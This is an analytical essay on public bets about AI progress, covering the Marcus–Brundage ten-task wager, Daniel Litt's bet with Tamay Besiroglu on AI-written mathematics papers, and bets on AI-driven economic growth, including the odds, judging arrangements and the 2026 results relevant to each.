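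A task counts if it is technically feasible for an AI at modest cost, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. An AI doesn't lose a point because nobody tried the task. This protects Brundage, since no company has much reason to spend $1 million on obituaries. But the judges might have to decide whether a system could write a Pulitzer-calibre book when none has written one, with little to go on except their general opinion of AI.

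The allowance for human effort is also hard to reconcile with tasks 7 to 9, which permit little or no human involvement. Presumably engineers may spend ten weeks setting up the system but may not work on the manuscript. If an editor spent those weeks reading hundreds of drafts and picked the best, the editor's taste would supply part of the skill that the task is supposed to test.

### Two misses

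The need to meet several conditions at once worked against the sceptics in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, but here it works against the optimist, Brundage. He loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. For him to win, AI therefore has to do at least one of those three, and if it does only one, it also has to do all seven of the others.

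Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Suppose each of the three prize-level tasks has the same chance of success, each of the other seven has a different one, and all ten are independent. For Brundage to reach 91%, the chances would have to be about this high:

| Chance on each of the other seven tasks | Chance needed on each prize-level task |
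|---|---|
| 100% | 55% |
| 95% | 73% |
| 90% | 86% |

The assumption of independence favors Brundage, because an AI that could write a great novel could probably also write a great screenplay, and one panel would judge both. In the extreme case where AI succeeds at all three prize-level tasks or at none, each would need a 91% chance even if the other seven were certain.

Several of Marcus's readers noticed how demanding this was. One told him he had "probably got a good deal", because hardly any humans can do tasks 7 to 9. Another wanted to join Marcus's side and would have accepted a threshold of seven or even six.

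The risk of a wrong ruling makes Brundage's position worse. If the panel had a 5% chance of ruling wrongly in either direction, he would need to be about 95% sure of the facts to break even. If that chance were above one in 11, he couldn't break even however sure he was, because he would win less than 91% of the time even if he were certain to be right. An error rate of one in 11 doesn't seem high for a bet whose terms include a phrase as subjective as "Oscar-calibre".

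### The note on the odds and the pledge

After publishing the bet, Marcus and Brundage added in a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence but not any lack of confidence on Marcus's part, and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They are right, because Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even.

A pledge in a footnote makes it less clear what the odds show about Brundage. Both men promise to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives $20,000, but to a charity of his choice. The result doesn't change how much either man pays, only who chooses the charities that receive the $22,000.

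The pledge lowers the stakes without changing the odds, provided both men would have given the money to charity anyway. Suppose Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good per dollar as his own. To him, losing is then equivalent to his own charity receiving $4,000 less, and winning to it receiving $400 more. The ratio is still ten to one, so his break-even probability remains 91%. But if he is donating only because of the bet, he pays $20,000 either way and the odds reveal little about how sure he is. Marcus and Brundage say the bet is meant to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion, and for that purpose their reputations probably matter more than the charities.

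### The amendments

Marcus and Brundage have since clarified two tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. This gives the judges examples to compare against, but it sets a professional standard for something the terms list among the abilities of ordinary adults.

The change to the proof task was larger. A computer can check a proof only if every definition and earlier theorem the proof relies on is also in a form the computer can read. Mathematicians have built libraries of these, but a research paper may depend on long chains of results missing from them. Under the original wording, which covered "arbitrary" proofs, an AI might have had to translate a whole field's results into that form before it could start on the paper.

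The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's setup and discussed them with Davis, who had first framed the task. The amended test uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Each proof may cite only results that are already in the libraries or that can be traced back to them within *N* additional pages of reading. Marcus and Brundage haven't said what *N* is.

The AI has to get all 20 proofs right. A system that succeeds on 90% of such proofs would pass only 12% of the time, and a system would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance of passing. If one of the published proofs contained a serious mistake, even a perfect system would fail unless the judges replaced the paper, which they probably could because they have the final say.

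This is the only one of the ten tasks with a set number of trials and a pass mark. One reader complained that the rest of the bet was open to cherry-picking, since anyone could get a legal brief with no invented cases by luck. Scott Alexander's bet with Vitor at least limited the number of tries.

### Judging calibre

The panel has "broad discretion". Marcus and Brundage must agree on its members, who may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Discretion is useful where written rules can't cover every case. For example, one reader described a holiday argument about how much of a Nazi sympathiser *The Sound of Music* makes the Baroness. Several of those arguing had seen the film more than five times and still weren't sure. One of the two bettors replied that nobody expected machines to be magic, and that as a judge he would accept a good answer that gave the considerations on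 each side.

Readers also discussed whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, which the film doesn't show. One stricter reader considered the evidence conclusive and wrote that an AI that missed it was "certainly not AGI". If that reader were on the panel, the balanced answer the bettor wanted would fail.

Judging whether work is of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre depends far more on opinion. A prize jury picks the best of the year's entries, but the panel has to decide whether a book would have deserved a prize in an unspecified year, without other entries to compare it with. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with prize-winning human ones that the judges haven't read. The AI would pass if the judges put its work in the human group.

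Hiding the authorship is a good idea, because judges who know that a machine wrote a novel may mark it down or be too impressed that it can write one. But sorting texts into human and machine is a version of the Turing test, and a dull book could pass it. The judges should rank the works by quality instead. If AI novels did about as well as recent finalists for the prize, it would be hard to argue that they fell short of the prize's standard. The judges would need to repeat the exercise for non-fiction, where much of the best work relies on interviews and archives.

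A similar comparison is hard to make for scientific discoveries. Nobel committees often wait many years to see whether a result holds up and how much other research it leads to, while the panel will have only months. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the kind of specialised system the bet was written to exclude. A reader proposed it because the people behind it shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but they received the prize for building the program, which took a great deal of human effort.

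### The ten tasks in December 2026

No panel has tested any of the tasks, and the published assessments are brief. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published in January 2025, Marcus (2025) predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. Taylor marked the prediction correct, and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero".

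Marcus is a party to the bet and was writing an attack on Musk, but the bet's terms give his count some support. The ordinary and expert tasks often use words like "reliably", "bug-free" and "without hallucinating". He complains that machines still make things up, and on a strict reading a single fabrication fails a task. The terms don't set a permitted error rate, so two fair judges could watch the same model and credit it with five tasks or none.

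The table gives a rough estimate of where each task stands, with the question that would probably decide it.

| Task | Likely position | What the judges would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | Probably within reach | How many wrong answers are too many |
| Films | Possibly within reach | Ambiguous plots, and when a viewer should laugh |
| Obituaries | Disputable | Whether the writing is good enough, as well as accurate |
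| Video games | Disputable | How many games stand for "almost any" |
| Legal briefs | Possibly within reach | How many briefs must be free of invented cases |
| Code | Within reach unless "bug-free" is literal | How hard the program is and how long to look for bugs |
| Proofs | Probably close | The value of *N*, and the choice of papers |
| Books | Not established | Taste |
| Screenplays | Not established | Taste |
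| Discoveries | Arguable in mathematics | Whether mathematics counts, and how important the result is |

The case that AI will succeed is strongest for the reading task. In April 2025, traders on the Manifold question *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* gave it a 96% chance. One trader worried that a chatbot could do well by absorbing study guides and term papers from the internet. Marcus and Brundage's version avoids this problem by using new novels and forbidding the AI to read reviews.

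The coding task's wording is a bigger obstacle than its length. The creator of the Manifold question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called "bug-free" silly and untestable, and used a looser standard instead. Traders gave that version an 80% chance in July 2025. One of Marcus's readers added that 10,000 lines can take very different amounts of work. An operating system's core is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and one programming language can fit hundreds of times as much logic into a line as another. AI has improved quickly at coding, though. In mid-January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March that forecast looked too conservative.

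AI has probably progressed most on the proof task since 2024. AI systems proved dozens of open theorems in 2026, some of them famous, and a system that can find new proofs should be close to being able to translate existing ones. But the task also requires consistency, because the system must get 20 out of 20, and nobody appears to have tried it on Marcus and Brundage's terms.

Brundage's best argument on task 9 rests on those same theorems. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but "Nobel-calibre" most naturally describes a result's importance, not its eligibility for the prize. It is less clear whether a proof is a "scientific discovery", or whether it shifts a paradigm if most mathematicians already believed the theorem. If the panel accepted a proof, Brundage could win without a great novel or screenplay, but AI would have to do all seven remaining tasks. If it had an independent 95% chance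 at each, the chance of doing all seven would be about 70%.

### Where the bet stands

The bet is open, and Marcus and Brundage don't appear to have named any judges. They also haven't said how many there should be or what happens if they can't agree on them. Nobody has the power to fill an empty judge's seat, which Kapor and Kurzweil gave to the Long Now Foundation in their bet. The parties to Brundage's StarCraft bet, which apparently had no arbiter either, never agreed on a result.

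The judges may also need to start before the deadline. They can take months to decide what AI could do at the end of 2027, but companies withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Unless someone runs the tests in time or saves enough of the models' output, the panel could end up judging systems it can no longer use.

In January 2025, soon after the bet was published, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Brundage a 17% chance. If the money were really at stake, a bettor in his position would lose about $16,000 on average at that probability. At the same time, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of Marcus's five original tasks before 2030, and 90% for the proofs alone. They evidently doubted that AI would do eight of the bet's ten tasks in three years to a panel's satisfaction,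 but were not sceptical about AI in general.

That 17% forecast is almost two years old and was probably too low, since Todd found that AI experts, the public and experienced forecasters had all underestimated progress over the 18 months he examined. A figure above 91% would be hard to defend even now, because the bet has no judges and no set error rates, and at least one task requires prize-level work that any eventual judges would have to accept.

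Brundage's last published forecast on the subject seems to be one from 2025 that Taylor lists. He expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, with very big developments before then. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that he seriously doubted Musk's latest forecast, which has the same deadline as the bet. If Musk is right, Brundage should win, because everything on the list of ten is digital apart from some kinds of scientific discovery.

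## Daniel Litt's wager on AI-written mathematics papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu at 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would still be unable to write first-rate mathematics papers on its own. Litt works on number theory and algebraic geometry, and he later prompted Marcus and Brundage to reword their task on translating proofs. Besiroglu had previously taken the sceptical side in the bet on benchmark scores and lost. Soon after his bet with Litt, he co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI.

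The bet grew out of an argument on X. Litt had posted a parody of AI hype in which AI would smell flowers for people, better than they could, and then become the flower. Besiroglu put up $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's August 2026 interview with Litt, *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Litt therefore needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average. He wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

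### Two versions of the terms

Besiroglu (2025) gives the fuller account of the wager in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a market he opened on Manifold. *Annals of Mathematics* is one of the most prestigious journals in the field. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes a shorter account that Litt gave on his blog in February 2026.

| Point | Besiroglu's market | Litt's blog |
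|---|---|---|
| Field | Number theory | Not specified |
| Quality | Papers published in *Annals* in 2025 | The best few papers published in 2025 |
| Cost | $100,000 of computing per paper, with no adjustment for inflation | Comparable to human experts |
| Date | What the best models can do in March 2030 | By 2030 |
| Autonomy | No detailed guidance on the mathematics | Autonomous |
| Judge | Litt | Litt |

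If an AI could reliably write number theory papers as good as a typical *Annals* paper, but never one of the year's best, Besiroglu would win under his own wording and lose under Litt's. A trader on the Manifold page estimated that the journal publishes around 40 papers a year, so "the best few" across all of mathematics is a much higher standard. If an AI wrote brilliant papers in geometry but no notable ones in number theory, Besiroglu would lose under his own wording and win under Litt's.

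The fixed and relative cost limits started out the same. Litt explained on the Manifold page that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. But if mathematicians with AI assistants could later write such a paper for $5,000, an AI that needed $50,000 would meet the fixed limit but not the relative one.

In the August interview, Litt said the bet was about number theory papers that he judged to match the 2025 *Annals*. His description matches Besiroglu's on field and quality, so Besiroglu's wording probably better reflects what they agreed. Both versions also fix the standard at 2025, which should keep it from rising as AI results become common. Litt would still have to remember in 2030 how hard a result had seemed five years earlier.

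A trader asked whether one paper would be enough. Litt answered that he understood the bet to be about a capability, so AI would have to be able to produce such papers repeatedly. But he said traders should expect the market to resolve to yes if an AI autonomously proved "the Riemann hypothesis or something".

### Litt as bettor and judge

Litt decides the bet himself, and Besiroglu can't appeal. Caplan also grades the exams in his own bet, but Barnett can take a disputed exam to another economist. Litt's arrangement was unusual enough that one trader told him he was "wrong" about what the market meant, until someone else pointed out that Litt was the judge.

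Besiroglu doesn't appear to have explained why he accepted this. One practical reason is that only a specialist can judge a number theory paper at this level, and few specialists would read one carefully to settle a bet with $1,000 at stake.

The odds also made the bet worthwhile for Besiroglu even if the judge was biased. If he thought AI had a 60% chance of success, but feared that Litt would wrongly deny a success a third of the time, he still had a 40% chance of collecting, and he needed only 25% to break even. At even money he would have needed 50%, and the same fear would have made the bet a bad one.

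Litt had his reputation to protect as well as his $750. He comments publicly on AI and mathematics, and other number theorists could read the same papers and judge his ruling. He also wrote that he planned to "err on the side of giving the win to Tamay" if the situation was unclear. Tamay Besiroglu couldn't enforce that, but everyone following the market could read it.

### How Litt changed his mind

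In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, Litt warned against reading too much into the result. In remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed several likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He also thought it obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which arrived 16 months later, was not clearly on the horizon.

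Early in 2026, a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They gave AI companies a week to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results that help to prove a larger theorem) from their own unreleased papers. OpenAI's model appeared to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that this was better than he had expected. But the mathematicians had chosen the statements to prove, which is a large part of writing a paper.

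In his February blog post, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. He had been pushing his dates forward slowly for a year, but he wrote the post mainly because he had misjudged what existing models could do. He still doubted that a model could invent something like a scheme, the basic object of modern algebraic geometry, and asked whether he could do so himself.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems where, it said, there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Litt conceded within days. He told Be Giant that a human who knew everything the models knew would almost certainly do very good mathematics, but in 2025 the models weren't doing any. He had therefore concluded that they lacked some abilities and would take a long time to acquire them. He said that some of these abilities turned out to be easy to acquire, and that the models could do without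 others because they were so far beyond people in other respects.

His next two essays focused more on what mathematicians should do now than on the bet, but they contain his most detailed views on the AI results. In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he noted that some of these results have a "last mile" flavour, finishing a problem after deep recent work by other people. He also noticed that the models kept solving the same problems. For example, three groups found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige almost at once, and two of them said that AI had found theirs. In September, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he wrote that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions", although they arguably remained worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining things.

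### The market after Litt's statement

Besiroglu's market gave AI a 63% chance in October 2025 and a 56% chance in December. It was back at 63% in April 2026, two months after the judge announced that he expected to lose.

Traders may have paid little attention to Litt's prediction that he would rule against himself because they already agreed with him. "I expect to lose" is consistent with any probability above 50%, and in late 2025 the traders already thought he would probably lose. The ruling would also depend on four more years of progress, which Litt couldn't foresee any better than they could. His statement was probably bigger news to people who knew him as a sceptic than to the traders.

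As in the market on Kurzweil's bet, the long wait also gave traders little reason to push the price up. Someone who thought the true probability was 90% and bought at 63% could expect to gain a little under 10% a year in play money.

Some traders also thought the milestone was nearly impossible. One put the probability in the single digits because public models kept making serious mistakes on any non-standard question. Another reasoned that at $100,000 a paper, a company could reproduce a year of *Annals* for $4 million, or produce a hundred times as many papers for $400 million. That trader thought this output would be worth more than everything human mathematicians produce in a year, so a yes would mean a runaway acceleration of technology was already under way. The calculation is fine, but the strangeness of the consequences is weak evidence about what models can do.

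### The 2026 results

Three events matter most for the wager's terms. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

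The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of 1/2. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. One of the October papers proved a weaker "quasi-Riemann" version, that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below *x* can then differ from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with roughly *x*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For *x* = 10¹⁶, those limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

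### Autonomy

Almost all the October results came from a simple prompt to a model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Naming an open problem is hardly "detailed guidance", so these results seem to satisfy the clause. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account. One of Besiroglu's traders would have bet on no, but worried that a company might hide the human help behind an impressive paper.

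Alpöge has been open about how he helped Claude. In the announcement, reproduced at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he describes setting out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the right analogue of it. Claude then got ahead of him. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, calls Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at "sculpting AI" to prove theorems, but says he can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

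So the theorem Litt had named as sufficient doesn't clearly satisfy his exception, which required the AI to prove it autonomously. Few people had expected a proof soon. Shortly before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters still expected one around 2035, and Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

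### Novelty

Besiroglu clarified that the AI must do new research, not just write a paper that looks like research. Solving an open problem passes that test. Litt's remark about the last mile applies to the quasi-Riemann proof, which relies partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). But the terms don't require new concepts, and finding that the proof didn't need any is also a discovery, because mathematicians had long expected that it would.

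### Cost

OpenAI said that each of its ten August results cost less than $2,000 at its list prices, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Later that month, Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. A cost limit per paper means little if failed attempts don't count towards it. When a trader asked about this, a reply that appears to be Litt's interpreted the $100,000 as the expected cost of getting a paper, including failed attempts.

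| Release | Cost of each attempt | Problems tried | Results | Cost per result, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Under $2,000 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | Under $100,000 |
| October | Roughly $100 to $1,000 | About 4,000 | 372 | Roughly $1,100 to $10,800 |

The calculation assumes that a failure costs as much as a success. Using the rumoured figure, it puts the August results almost exactly at the cost limit in Besiroglu's terms. The October results were far cheaper.

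Most of the October papers wouldn't belong in *Annals*, though, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts only 63% of the problems as fully solved. A better calculation divides the cost of the whole batch, about $400,000 to $4 million, by the number of papers that are good enough. The cost per paper is then within the limit if at least four papers are good enough on the low estimate, or at least 40 on the high one. This calculation excludes the quasi-Riemann paper, because OpenAI produced it outside its standard procedure and probably spent much more on it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of the Riemann proof.

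### Quality

If quality means the importance of the theorem, AI has met the standard. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended accepting the unit distance paper without hesitation if a human had submitted it to *Annals*. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine in October that the quasi-Riemann proof was the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin".

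Mathematicians have also criticized how the papers are written. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which the October release also settled. In messages published by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*, she said the paper was so horribly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that its citations were often irrelevant. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quoted Melissa Lee of Monash University on a colleague who tried to read another of the papers and, as a journal editor, would have thrown it "straight into the bin". The problem was common enough that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited the mathematical community to help rewrite the papers.

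An editor who received a badly written proof of a famous conjecture would more likely send it back for revision. Litt and Besiroglu didn't say whether the AI may revise its paper, or whether a human may tell it which parts are unclear. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. The theorem would suit any journal, but the wager's milestone is a paper, and no readable one exists. Claude's attempts to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. Independent mathematicians checked the code with several programs the next day.

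### Field

The unit distance problem belongs to discrete geometry. Its solution uses algebraic number theory, but a judge would have to read Besiroglu's wording generously to count it. It would fit more easily under Litt's wording, which doesn't mention a field.

The October release contains several results in number theory proper. Besides the quasi-Riemann proof, a 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. David Hilbert posed the problem for whole numbers, and mathematicians have known the answer to that version since 1970. The proof depends on two other number theory papers from the release. These four papers are a small sample, but they are more than the single lucky result that Litt wanted to exclude.

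The models' best work covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, so it can't establish breadth. Litt told Be Giant he had imagined that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, and that this was "definitely not true". An Epoch AI podcast took its title from his view that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, meaning very strong on some problems and weak on others that look similar. He had foreseen the difficulty in 2025, when he wrote that he wasn't sure how the market should resolve if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others. He had promised to decide unclear cases like this in Besiroglu's favour.

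### Where the bet stands

Litt conceded in early August 2026, more than three years before the deadline. He said in the same interview that the milestone "still has not happened" and that he expected it very soon, so he was conceding as a bettor, not ruling as the judge. As of December 2026, he doesn't appear to have published a ruling on whether the October and November results meet the milestone. Neither man appears to have announced a payment.

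If Litt ruled now, he would have good reason to decide for Besiroglu. The October number theory papers are as important as the terms require and were apparently produced with the required autonomy, most for well under the cost limit. The strongest argument for waiting is that many of the papers are barely readable, and the next strongest is that the models do well on only a narrow range of problems, though both shortcomings could be resolved before 2030.

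The concession settles the bet between the two men, but not necessarily Besiroglu's market on Manifold. That market concerns what models can do in March 2030 and depends on Litt's judgement, so traders could fairly ask for a ruling on the milestone itself. Paying in August 2026 instead of March 2030 would cost Litt about $100 in interest at 4%, and he would give up whatever chance he still had of winning. Besiroglu made the same kind of choice in December 2023, when he conceded the benchmark bet two years early.

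## Wagers settled by economic statistics

Besiroglu could win his bet with Litt only if a number theorist thought well of a paper. Other bettors avoid such questions by betting on AI's effects on the economy, which government agencies already measure. The writer Freddie deBoer, an AI sceptic, explained the appeal in February 2026, in a passage the economist Arnold Kling quoted in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer complained that terms like AGI have no scientific definition and "let people move the goalposts endlessly". He argued that if AI were about to revolutionise everything, jobs, wages, productivity or inequality should change dramatically.

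In 2023, the year he conceded the benchmark bet, Barnett bet Caplan that real gross world product (the world's annual output, adjusted for inflation) would exceed its previous peak by more than 30% in some year before 2043. As Caplan explained in *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett risks $500 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is 20%. Barnett has a similar bet with Ted Sanders, at the same odds and twice the stakes, that he can also win if the world's energy consumption jumps by more than 30%.

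Barnett thinks growth could speed up because people can copy AI workers far faster than they can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones such as building permits that take a decade. He asked how world output could more than double in a year under such conditions, but Barnett needs a rise of only 30% to win.

Barnett and Caplan measure the stakes in S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023, because $2,000 might be a trivial sum after explosive growth. This also changes the odds. If shares rose tenfold in a boom and threefold otherwise, Barnett would either collect $20,000 or pay $1,500, so he would break even in dollars if the chance of a boom were 7%. Caplan can protect himself by owning $2,000 of the same shares.

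### The Moll–MacAskill bet

In August 2026, five people agreed on X to a much larger bet, on whether US output per person would rise by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the summary of their terms, divides it into three bets at odds of 4:1. Those involved included William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, and Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics.

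| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

MacAskill's side breaks even if its chance of winning is 60,000/300,000, or 20%, and Moll's side breaks even at 80%. Ho bears most of the risk, since he would owe $200,000 if he lost.

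The adjudicator is in effect the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes real GDP per head every quarter. If *y* is that figure, MacAskill's side wins as soon as some quarter *Q* satisfies

*y*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *y* in any quarter up to a year before *Q*.

Comparing output per head with its highest earlier figure prevents a dispute about recessions. Suppose output per head falls from 100 to 85 in a severe recession and then recovers almost completely.

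| | Output per head | Change from a year earlier | Change from the earlier peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 100 | – | – |
| One year later | 85 | −15% | −15% |
| Two years later | 99 | +16.5% | −1% |

Under a simple rule about annual growth, the recovery would win MacAskill the bet even though Americans would still be slightly poorer than before the recession. Under the agreed rule, output would have to reach 115, 35% above the low point. Moll posted this clause, which protects his side.

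MacAskill posted a rule that protects his side of the wager. Even if official statistics come to count AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will divide output by the number of human beings. Without this rule, adding 34 million AI systems to the US population of about 340 million would cut measured output per head by 9%. A real rise of 20% would then appear as 9%, and MacAskill would lose because of a change in who counts as a resident.

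The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, about a month apart, and revises its figures in later years. A quarter could show growth of 15.1% at first and 14.9% a month later. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will rely on the third estimate. A single release outside that range can settle the bet, and later revisions can't reopen it.

An odd case would arise if the third estimate for some quarter were 14.3% and the BEA raised it a year later, while the bet was still open. A revision to 15.2% would fall inside the band, so the bettors would go back to the third estimate and MacAskill's side wouldn't win. With a revision to 15.6%, MacAskill's side apparently would win, because the terms accept any BEA release.

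The stakes rise with consumer prices, so the loser can't benefit from seven years of inflation, as Caplan hoped to in his exam bet. At 3% a year, Moll's $40,000 would become about $50,000 by early 2034. Nobody has paid in advance, so neither side forgoes the interest that made Barnett's $500 prepayment to Caplan expensive. But the winners will have to trust the losers to pay, as Levy did when he waited for Kozdrowicki's £250. The separate pairings make clear who owes whom. If MacAskill wins, Moll would pay a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks, while the other four would receive cash.

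A neutral arbiter will decide the bet if the bettors dispute the result or the BEA abandons the series. The bettors haven't named an arbiter, so they may have to agree on one while arguing over $240,000. This omission is less serious than in Marcus and Brundage's bet, because here an arbiter is needed only if the statistic doesn't settle the bet.

The bet is still open as of December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was also on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson was on Moll's. It gave Moll's position as $80,000 against $20,000, which would be consistent with Patel joining on the same terms as MacAskill.

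### How much growth is enough

The 15% threshold is demanding, even for people who expect AI to transform the economy. Seven years of growth at 12% would make Americans 2.2 times as rich, and MacAskill would still lose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push growth in total output to about 10–15% a year. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, total growth of 15% would mean growth of 14.4% per head.

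Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. They still considered annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and thought 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in that time, while 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich, and a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

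Standard growth theory does allow an explosion. Normally, adding more machines helps less and less because there are only so many workers to use them, but machines that replace the workers remove that limit. Moll and Imas argue that five things must all go right for this to happen soon:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
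- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively too.

If AI makes some things nearly free, people will spend more of their income on things it can't make, such as care from another person or a house in a good location. Those sectors grow more slowly, so as they make up more of the economy, they hold back its growth.

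MacAskill's side breaks even at a 20% chance of all five. If the five were equally likely and independent, each would need a 72% chance to reach that. They are probably correlated, which helps MacAskill, but the deadline is less than eight years away.

Other models predict explosive growth on weaker assumptions. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth could exceed 20% once AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30% required automating about 50–70% of them. The result surprised Epoch AI, and it depends on assumptions like those Moll and Imas question. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

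Tabarrok often calls a bet a tax on bullshit, but he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side in this one was bluffing. He would take Moll's side of the bet.

### Caplan and Karnofsky on world output

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse. His bet with Caplan, described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, covers both possibilities. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky would break even on average if his chance of winning were one in six (1,000/6,000).

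For output to quadruple in 20 years, it must grow by an average of 7.2% a year. At 3% a year, it would rise by only about 80%. If growth stayed at 3% until 2034, it would then have to average 11.5% for ten years. Sustained growth like this would win the bet for Karnofsky but not for someone in MacAskill's position, who needs a single year of extraordinary growth. A year of 15% growth followed by stagnation would have the opposite result.

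Karnofsky and Caplan also chose not to rely on official statistics. They agreed to judge output "conceptually", including production that statisticians might leave out. Karnofsky's example is AI systems that build huge amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes, without selling anything to people. National statistics offices might not count this, but it would be evidence that things had become as strange as he expects.

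Caplan then has to estimate the output of an economy that nobody is measuring. He is again judging his own bet, and Karnofsky, unlike Barnett, cannot appeal the decision. The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output reached one of the two thresholds. A reader joked that Caplan might win with output at 3.99 times its 2024 level, but any estimate would be so uncertain that a figure that close would almost certainly count as plausible.

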